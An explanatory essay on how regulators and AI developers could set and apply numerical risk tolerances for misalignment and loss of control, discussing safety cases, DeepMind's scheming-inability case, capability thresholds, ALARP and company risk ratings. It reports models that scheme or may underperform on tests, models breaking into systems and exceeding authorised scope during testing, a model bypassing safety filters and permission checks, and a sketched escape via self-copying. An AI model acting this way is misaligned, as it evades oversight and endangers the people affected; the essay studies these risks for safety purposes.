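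In the worked example, two independent arguments with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw each would both be flawed 1 time in a million, which is just low enough to support the claim. If one in ten of the flaws in the first argument also undermined the second, both would be flawed 1 time in 10,000, and the total risk would be about 1 in a million. Arguments about misalignment often share a weakness like this. A developer might argue from one set of tests that its model cannot deceive people, and from another set that it is not inclined to, but both arguments could fail if the model recognised the tests.

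### Assessing confidence piece by piece

Nobody can look up the chance that a new safety case is flawed, so safety engineers try to judge it by examining the case's parts. One of the most developed methods is Assurance 2.0, by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the developer first builds a positive case in which every step follows logically and the evidence for each basic claim is strong. Reviewers then search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, and the developer has to answer each one or change the system. Any remaining doubts go on a list, and someone must assess the risk each poses and decide whether to accept it.

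The aim is a case supported well enough that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Until the developer has dealt with a defeater (a reason to doubt part of the case), the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top one. This strictness is useful for misalignment because the developer cannot use good results elsewhere in the case to offset an unanswered doubt about whether the model hides its abilities.

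The weak point is the list of remaining doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby require a risk assessment for each doubt, but Barrett and colleagues found no method for doing one. In Barrett and colleagues' example, the developer relies on monitoring to catch new types of attack, and the remaining doubt is whether it will notice them within a day. The risk of a delay is hard to assess because nobody can foresee what harm a new type of attack would do. Misalignment is similar, since nobody can foresee what a deceptive model would do before the monitors caught it.

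Once a safety case's logic is sound, Assurance 2.0 allows engineers to calculate their confidence in its top claim from the probabilities they assign to each piece of evidence and each assumption. They can multiply these probabilities, which treats the items as independent, or add up the doubts. If there are seven items with a 1% doubt each, the doubts total 7%, which leaves at least 93% confidence. This minimum holds however the items are related, because the chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

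Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on their seven-day example, which has seven parts that each needed a probability. With made-up figures, such as 60% for the monitoring evidence and 90% for the evidence on revising the safety case, multiplying the probabilities gave 20% confidence overall, and subtracting the summed doubts from 100% left none. Reaching 95% overall required about 99.3% for each part. A complete safety case would have many more parts, and with 50 parts at 99% each, multiplication gives about 60% overall.

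To reach the 99.9999% confidence in the worked example, the doubt about each of the seven parts would have to be about 1 in 7 million. Experts can't judge doubt that precisely. For example, nobody can distinguish a 1 in 7 million doubt about whether staff follow a procedure from a 1 in 100,000 doubt.

Multiplying also penalises thoroughness, because a developer that states an assumption others leave hidden adds another number below 100%, which lowers its overall figure. Bloomfield and Rushby let engineers adjust the result by hand to correct for this, but that brings back the personal judgement the calculation was meant to limit. They also warn that the absolute figures mean little, and recommend using them mainly to compare versions of an argument and for less critical systems.

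Of the 19 practitioners interviewed in a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and only one had a positive view. An earlier review of methods for quantifying confidence found that some gave implausible results, and that the methods' inventors had usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them.

These objections count against presenting 95% as a measurement. They count less against Ord and colleagues' formula, which is useful even with rough figures. For example, a regulator that thinks the chance of a flaw is somewhere between 1% and 20% knows enough to refuse approval under a limit of 1 in 100 million.

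### What the tests of one model supported

High confidence in a claim can come from prior belief rather than from the evidence. Someone whose confidence that a model cannot deceive its developers rises from 90% to 95% after testing has learned much less than someone whose confidence rises from 50% to 95%. Assurance 2.0 therefore includes measures of how much the evidence changes confidence. The Eells measure subtracts the earlier probability from the later one, which gives 0.05 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. The Keynes measure takes the logarithm of the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one.

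Evidence should raise our confidence in a claim when that evidence would be surprising if the claim were false. Suppose we are 90% sure that a model lacks the skill to hide its actions, and it then fails a set of tests of that skill. If a model without the skill would fail 95% of the time and a model with it only 5% of the time, our confidence rises to 99.4%. But a model that had the skill and wanted to conceal it might fail on purpose 80% of the time, and then the same results would raise our confidence only to 91.4%.

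Google DeepMind has published a safety case that depends on tests of this kind. The company argues that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It reasons that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and basic situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of its own circumstances to act on them. Gemini failed tests of these abilities, so the company concludes that it lacks at least one of them.

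*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the case, spending about a day a week on it for three months. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but weak support to the claim that matters, which is that the model lacks such stealth where DeepMind would use it. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness.

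The best evidence was the model's poor performance on tasks that required it to cover its tracks or get past a monitoring program. But DeepMind mostly tested the model on its own, while in use it might have tools, long-term memory and other software around it. Few people took the tests for comparison, and the reviewers found no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed. DeepMind had acknowledged several of these doubts in its paper.

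The reviewers gave verdicts such as "weak" and "moderate" because numbers would have been too subjective. They also found weighing the evidence more useful than the results. Their caution is sensible, but a regulator needs numbers to use the formula.

The first branch of the argument may be the more vulnerable. DeepMind noted that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, and inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers responded with examples of accidents that caused large losses without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost over $460 million in 45 minutes.

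CrowdStrike is a valid example, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths. Accidents also differ from a deliberate campaign, in which a model would have to avoid attention for long enough to do lasting damage. Still, the examples show that a single change can get past ordinary controls and do great harm, so DeepMind has assumed, but not established, that a model would need stealth at the level of top humans. In Ord and colleagues' terms, this is a doubt about the theory, which better tests of Gemini's stealth would not reduce.

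The reviewers judged the case by the standards of a product release decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as research. They also set out to find fault, as reviewers of safety cases should. Even so, they described the case as unusually explicit about its argument and its weaknesses. They gave no overall confidence figure because they thought one would have little value until DeepMind had dealt with the defeaters.

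Data from real use can change confidence in a safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a way to recalculate confidence from indicators that operators monitor, in which any violation of an indicator immediately refutes the claim attached to it. The first break-in would have refuted a claim that an agent never enters systems without permission. For an irreversible loss of control, the indicators would have to cover the early steps, since a violation at the last step would come too late to act on.

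### Safety cases that begin before training

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI researchers have taken up the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They argue that the usual reason for adopting safety cases is their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and that this reason no longer applies if developers leave out the practices behind that record.

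Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. Most are written to decide whether to release a finished model, and they rely on tests having found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case that starts with the choice of training data and design and continues until the developer retires the system. Otherwise a company may produce what the field calls "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made.

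This criticism has some force for misalignment. A model could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and evidence about how its developer trained it depends less on its behavior in tests. But a record of careful decisions would add less confidence for an AI model than it does for an aircraft engine, because aircraft engineers know which design choices prevent which failures, while AI developers do not yet know which training choices prevent hidden aims.

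Feakins and colleagues sketch an example safety case whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two dangers: the system's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its trainers want in order to protect different aims of its own. For each, they argue that the developer has controlled the danger during development, at release and afterwards. They support each stage with evidence from existing research, including studies of training against scheming, an automated tool for auditing models, and methods for monitoring deceptive alignment.

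They admit that they are less certain how to define deceptive alignment than the other danger. They also cite research by OpenAI and Apollo, which reports that a training method called deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer might accept the remaining risk. That would be a large concession, because a 1% rate in tests applies to real use only if the model schemes as often in use as in tests, and deceptive alignment would make that false. Even if the rate did hold in use, it would be too high for most of the limits in the table unless scheming rarely led to disaster.

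Feakins and colleagues also note that even a tiny chance of existential catastrophe seems to give an infinite risk, and suggest that ALARP could ease the problem. But if the harm were infinite, no cost of preventing it would be grossly disproportionate, so ALARP needs a cap on the loss, like any other cost-benefit rule.

Their point about timing gained weight in the summer of 2026, when models caused problems before release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal testing. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A safety case about release would not have covered the testing or the training run.

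A safety case for a training run would need a different kind of evidence, because the finished model does not exist yet. The developer could test earlier models and check the training environment, but it would have to assume that the new model will not differ from its predecessors in some dangerous way. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case raised a version of this problem. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so the company is working to improve the same abilities it claims the model lacks. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what observations would invalidate it. For a training run, that would mean deciding beforehand which test results would stop the run.

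Whoever approves the run also has to understand the case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that hurried developers who use AI to write their documents will produce safety cases that look coherent but that nobody understands. They propose that the decision-maker should write a statement of what they do and do not understand, and should be able to explain the case, use it to make predictions and challenge it. They devised tests of these abilities but have not tried them on anyone.

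### The missing figure for misalignment

None of these proposals states a confidence level for misalignment. DeepMind's paper calls its model "almost certainly incapable" of the harm in question, and the reviewers noted that the paper did not analyze how much confidence the claim needed. The text of *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives no figure for deceptive alignment. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried their approach on a fictional robotics company whose AI coding agent might scheme, and considered the example too immature for a confidence assessment. The 95% in the earlier study by Barrett and Fox was illustrative and concerned cyberattacks.

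A regulator could still work from whatever confidence a reviewer is willing to state. If a reviewer were 95% confident in an exceptionally good case for a model's alignment, and the risk of losing control were 1% a year if the case was flawed, the total risk could be as high as 1 in 2,000 a year, even if the developer's own estimate is zero. That is 50,000 times Russell's looser limit. At 99% confidence the figure is 1 in 10,000. To show that the risk is much lower, the developer would need independent arguments, or some reason to think that people would keep control even if its main argument were wrong.

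## Making the decision when the estimate is uncertain

Once a developer has a risk tolerance, an estimate of the risk, and some idea of how far to trust the argument behind the estimate, someone still has to decide whether to train the system, release it or switch it off. The simplest rule is to go ahead whenever the estimate is below the tolerance. Koessler and colleagues think AI developers should not yet rely on that rule, and the difficulty of estimating the risk is only one of their reasons.

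### Why a threshold should inform the decision

A company can use a risk threshold directly, as most industries do, by estimating the risk before a training run or release and adding safety measures until the estimate is within the limit. It can also use the threshold indirectly, by working out in advance which model abilities would push the risk over the limit and making those abilities its capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use their safety goals to judge whether existing plants need new equipment.

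Under the indirect method, a regulator might tolerate a 1 in a million yearly chance of loss of control. Analysts describe how an agent might escape, perhaps by getting out of its test environment, copying itself to rented computers and earning the money to pay for them. They then estimate how skilled the agent would have to be for the chance of the whole sequence to exceed 1 in a million without extra protection. If they estimate that it would have to succeed in half its attempts to copy itself to a new machine, that success rate becomes the capability threshold. Testers can check whether an agent reaches it, so nobody has to estimate a probability on the day of release. But the threshold depends on the analysts' estimate, so an error in that estimate affects every later decision.

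Koessler and colleagues recommend using the indirect method first and adding the direct comparison as a check, in case a capability threshold is wrongly set or out of date. In both uses, they want the risk threshold to be one consideration among several, mainly because the estimates are unreliable, and also because a company that must stop above a certain figure has an incentive to produce a lower estimate.

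Analysts could easily bring an estimate under the threshold by lowering each input slightly. Suppose the tolerance is 1 in a million, and analysts split the path to disaster into four steps with chances of 10%, 5%, 2% and 2%. The product is 2 in a million, so the company has to stop. If they lower each figure by a fifth, to 8%, 4%, 1.6% and 1.6%, the product is about 0.8 in a million and the company can go ahead. No outsider could prove that the analysts should have said 10% rather than 8%, and the analysts themselves might not notice that they had been optimistic.

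Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. A company could also have a different assessor estimate each step in a risk scenario. For a biological attack, one person would estimate how much AI helps with the idea, another how much it helps with obtaining the material, and so on. Assessors who see only one step cannot easily tell which answer would let the company proceed, so it is harder for them to skew the estimate deliberately. This would not help if all the assessors were too optimistic, and a company that chose its own assessors could choose optimists.

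Fixing the limit in advance, as Kent proposed for the colliders, at least stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common limit also lets the company compare dangers. Without one, it might tolerate far more risk from an agent that can copy itself than from a model with knowledge of biology, because it chose the two capability thresholds separately.

Koessler and colleagues give several examples of how a risk threshold could inform a decision without determining it. A company that exceeds the threshold could have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or run deeper tests with outsiders. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggest is too lax, if the capabilities are very useful or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates.

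That freedom is hard to defend for loss of control. When a harm is irreversible, distrust of the estimate is a reason for more caution, and Koessler and colleagues themselves recommend a wider margin of safety in such cases. A regulator could stop an activity whenever the estimate is above the tolerance, but require more than an estimate below the tolerance to permit it. An unreliable estimate could then cause unnecessary delays, and the regulator would have to weigh the harm from those delays against the harm it was trying to prevent.

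### The blanks in the Berkeley template

A threshold cannot inform a decision until someone supplies the numbers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes thresholds for eight kinds of risk. Its thresholds for autonomous models are mostly capability thresholds. For example, a model crosses one if it can copy itself or get its own code out of the company's control, or if it substantially speeds up AI research.

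Raman and colleagues think such thresholds should ideally come with probabilities. Their example is a model that carries out research by itself and speeds up machine learning by y%, "with a corresponding z% increase in the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios". They leave both percentages blank. They say they are offering a template, not drawing red lines, and they want regulators to help set the limits.

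A company could measure y, the amount a model speeds up research, by timing projects with and without it. To calculate z, the resulting increase in the chance of losing control, the company would need a theory linking the two, and nobody has one. Anyone who calls z the increase "corresponding" to y is assuming that analysts can calculate one from the other.

The wording also doesn't specify what z% is a percentage of. If the chance of losing control is 1 in a million and z is 10, a proportional increase raises it to 1.1 in a million, but an increase of 10 percentage points raises it to just over 10%. A limit on proportional increases would also let the risk build up. Twenty models in a row could each raise the chance by 5% without breaking a 10% limit, and together multiply it by about 2.7. Raman and colleagues warn that judging each new model only by comparison with those already available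 is a "slippery slope".

Because developers may underestimate a model's abilities, Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds well below the dangerous level. For models that anyone can download, they suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. If self-replication is the red line for autonomy, they would put the threshold several levels below it. They say they prefer thresholds that are "good, not perfect". These margins make the template more useful, because a developer can act on them while z is still blank. But without z, nobody can tell whether a margin of several levels keeps the risk of losing control at 1 in a million or 1 in a hundred.

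### One case under three rules

Suppose a regulator limits the chance of extinction through loss of control to 1 in a million a year. A developer estimates the risk from its new system at 1 in 10 million a year. Reviewers think there is a 1 in 20 chance that the developer's argument fails, and that if it does, the risk is 1% a year. Three plausible rules give different answers about whether the system meets the limit.

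| Rule | Yearly risk it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the estimate with the tolerance | 1 in 10 million | Passes with a tenfold margin |
| Include the chance that the argument fails | About 1 in 2,000 | Fails by a factor of about 500 |
| Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Either figure | The developer must look for further reductions |

The first rule is the easiest to apply, but it doesn't specify which estimate to use. Raman and colleagues discuss this choice for studies of how much a model improves people's performance, where a developer might compare either the average result or the top of the confidence interval with the threshold. Suppose the developer's experts give a middle estimate of 1 in 10 million, with a 95% range from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 1.6 in a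 million, because the few high values add far more to the average than the many low ones. Against a threshold of 1 in a million, the middle estimate passes, the mean narrowly fails, and the top of the range fails by a factor of ten.

When the range overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend collecting a larger sample to narrow the range. That works for an experiment with volunteers, but not when the range comes from experts disagreeing about an event that has never happened.

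The second rule uses the formula for flawed arguments from the previous section, where a 5% chance of a flaw and a 1% risk after a flaw also gave a total of about 1 in 2,000 a year. The reviewers' two figures are guesses, but the total would exceed the limit even if both were much lower. A 1% chance of a flaw and a 0.1% risk after a flaw would give a total of about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is ten times the limit.

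This rule also changes what the developer should work on, since lowering its own estimate would barely affect the total. To pass, it would have to cut either the chance that its argument is flawed from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 11,000, or the risk if the argument is flawed from 1% to about 1 in 55,000. Cutting the risk would mean preparing to be wrong about the model, for example by isolating it, limiting the number of copies and rehearsing a shutdown. Under the first rule, these preparations wouldn't count because the developer has already passed.

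The second rule is also harder to manipulate. The developer needed only four small adjustments to pass the first. To pass the second by argument alone, it would have to claim more than 99.99% confidence in its own reasoning, which a reviewer could recognise as implausible. A simple chatbot with no access to other computers might still pass the second rule with the same 1 in 20 chance of a flawed argument, because it could do very little even if the developer had misjudged its aims.

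ALARP adds a duty that neither comparison includes. HSE's figure implies a value of £13 quadrillion for eight billion lives, so a risk of 1 in 10 million a year has an expected loss of £1.3 billion a year. With a factor of ten for gross disproportion, the developer would have to adopt any measure that halved the risk for less than about £6.6 billion a year, even after passing the first rule. At a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, the expected loss is about £6.6 trillion a year, and almost any effective measure would be worth its cost.

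However, ALARP alone sets no level of risk at which the developer must stop. A company facing a risk of 1 in 2,000 could adopt every affordable measure, reduce the risk to 1 in 3,000, and claim to have complied. The regulator could answer that leaving the system switched off is also a measure, but then the two would have to agree on what the system's benefits are worth. British practice avoids this problem by combining ALARP with an upper limit that applies whatever the cost. For loss of control, that would mean using the second rule for the upper limit and ALARP below it.

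### What developers have committed to

Few developers have published enough for an outsider to apply these rules. In December 2025, SaferAI researchers scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

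None of the 12 stated a tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but did not say how likely such harm could be before it would stop. xAI gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind explicitly set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, saying its thresholds for that risk were "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

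The low scores partly reflect the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues took from SaferAI's own framework. That framework starts from a risk tolerance, so a company that followed the advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds would lose marks for doing so. This only partly excuses the companies, because Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to inform the capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues found no company that showed its safeguards would keep the risk below a stated tolerance. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

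Some policies let a company relax its standards if its rivals do. Stelling and colleagues cite a clause under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. The reason is that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause. A fixed limit on the total risk would rule out this reasoning.

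The law gives companies some reason to keep their risk thresholds vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. It would be much harder to prosecute a company for breaking a promise to keep risk "acceptable" than for breaking a promise to keep the yearly risk below 1 in a million.

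The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding about the form of the criteria. Signatories must define measurable tiers, based on model capabilities, for each of the main systemic risks, including loss of control. Estimates of risk are optional, so a company can comply using capability thresholds alone. Signatories must also explain how they use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, allow a margin of safety for uncertainty, and not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. In the worked case, the code does not specify which of the three rules to apply, but the margin of safety gives the European regulator grounds to object if the developer used the first rule and ignored the chance of a flawed argument.

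### What "very low" and "low" mean

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in publishing an overall judgement of the risk from misalignment, though in words rather than numbers. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report independently, and Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers. Hubinger later estimated a chance above 10% that humanity goes extinct within a decade, but this need not contradict the report, which covered only the models in use in the summer of 2025.

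The wording then shifted slightly as the models improved. Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was better at working around restrictions, and the company had found errors in its own training, monitoring and security. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model and its test results. The risk rating relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already rated very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying signs. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the full rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

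Six days later the company disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three such incidents, in which a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute reported a fourth incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately allowed internet access. In all four cases the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

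In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's view that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. Anthropic moved to the higher one because it had become less certain. This applies the second rule from the worked case without numbers. The estimate inside the argument stayed the same, but the company trusted the argument less and so raised its rating of the overall risk.

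On 1 September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 repeated the "low" rating, although the evidence in its summary is mixed. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found no deliberate underperformance, openly malicious acts or long-term deception. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model got around safety filters or permission checks, apparently to finish a user's task. That could still mean almost 1,000 cases per 10 million responses. The model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. If it is, the lack of more serious findings from monitoring is weaker evidence that the risk is low.

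The summaries of these documents give no probability for "very low" or "low", so readers cannot tell how far the risk rose. Both ratings would meet the limit in the worked case if they meant 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million a year, but neither would if they meant 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use under the higher rating, so it evidently considers a "low" risk tolerable, but readers cannot judge whether they would agree.

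Describing risk in words also makes mistakes harder to spot. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of an earlier system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had described the alignment risk as "low", while the main text called it "very low". Only someone who compared the two passages could have noticed, because either label would have seemed reasonable given the evidence. Raman and colleagues want a threshold to be specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict, but two evaluators who agreed completely on the evidence about a model could still disagree over whether its risk was "low" or "very low".

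Anthropic could reasonably reply that any number would be false precision. A compromise would be to define each term as a range, for instance "very low" as below 1 in a million a year and "low" as between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year. The company would not need to claim a precise estimate, and readers would know whether a change of wording meant the risk had passed a limit.

### What a number would have added for GPT-6.1 Astra

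In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI apparently did not need a numerical threshold to make this decision about misalignment, because it had already seen the model do something it was not supposed to do.

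A numerical tolerance would probably have led to the same decision, but more awkwardly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model exceeds its authority in 1% of tasks and users give it a million tasks a day. It would take 3.65 million unauthorised actions a year. To keep the yearly chance of an irreversible loss of control below 1 in a million, the chance that any one of those actions leads to such a loss would have to be below about 1 in 3.65 trillion. Nobody could show that the chance was that low, so OpenAI would have had to withhold the model or rely on an unsupported figure.

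A company under pressure to release a model might choose an unsupported risk estimate. Its analysts could argue that people have contained every known incident, assign a tiny probability to escalation, and report that the model is within the risk limit. A rule that the model must stay within its authorised scope is harder to argue around because testers can check it directly, so in this case it gave a better reason to stop than the risk limit did.

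The decision not to release the model in October does not establish how reliable the model must be before OpenAI can release it. A numerical tolerance would have been more useful for that later decision. If the failure rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, the company could call that a hundredfold improvement and go ahead, even though in the invented example there would still be 36,500 unauthorised actions a year. If OpenAI published a tolerance, it would have to explain how often those actions could lead to irreversible harm, and critics could check the explanation. Outsiders could also see whether the company had relaxed its standard after a competitor released a similar model.

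A risk threshold would also apply to more than a model's release. A company that keeps a model from the public can still run it on its own computers, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. In August, according to Axios, Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one, but it was not slowing development broadly. If the limit covers the total chance of losing control, the company has to count the risk from internal use and cannot meet the limit just by cancelling a launch.

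### Limited, justified and modifiable

A regulator could also judge misalignment by criteria that do not depend on a single number. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that no system can be fully aligned, because people disagree about values and change them over time, so developers should aim to make the remaining misalignment acceptable. It sets three conditions: the risk left after all safety measures must be limited, the decision to tolerate that risk must be justified, and the assessment must remain open to revision. The conditions are for robots that keep learning after people start using them. The paper's main comparison is with a playground, where children will sometimes fall but should never fall far or onto concrete.

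A risk is limited when there are credible limits to the harm. Besides likelihood and severity, van Lier and colleagues would consider how many people are exposed, whether the effects are reversible, what resources the system has, and whether small risks could add up. They state that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out any system with even a tiny chance of escaping permanently, which brings back the problems of zero tolerance.

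The condition works better for smaller failures. A coding agent that often edits the wrong file may be acceptable if it can reach only one folder and the user can restore the files. The same agent would not be acceptable with access to a hospital's records, even if it made the mistake less often. A regulator could use this condition for misalignment that people can repair and keep a numerical limit for irreversible loss of control.

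Whether a risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. Van Lier and colleagues point out that a company, a market or even a majority may accept a technology whose risks are ethically unacceptable, for example because the people affected lack information or alternatives. A company's own rating of "low" cannot by itself justify the risk, because most of the people who would suffer from a loss of control had no part in choosing the rating. A numerical rating would not justify it either, unless those people or their governments had some say in it.

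The last condition is that people can revise the assessment as they learn more. Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in stages, first in public settings and then in private homes, and would stop if the risk could no longer be limited or justified. AI developers could similarly give an agent to a few users on isolated computers before allowing it onto the open internet.

A risk assessment is modifiable only while people can still withdraw the system, and this condition is harder to meet for software than for a household robot. A robot that learns something dangerous is still in one house, whereas an AI agent might copy itself elsewhere before anyone revised the assessment. A deceptive model could also behave well in the early stages and misbehave only once it had wider access. A company cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone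 may have downloaded them. A developer that relied on revising its assessment would therefore have to show at every stage that withdrawal worked, for example by switching the system off in a rehearsal before giving it more access.
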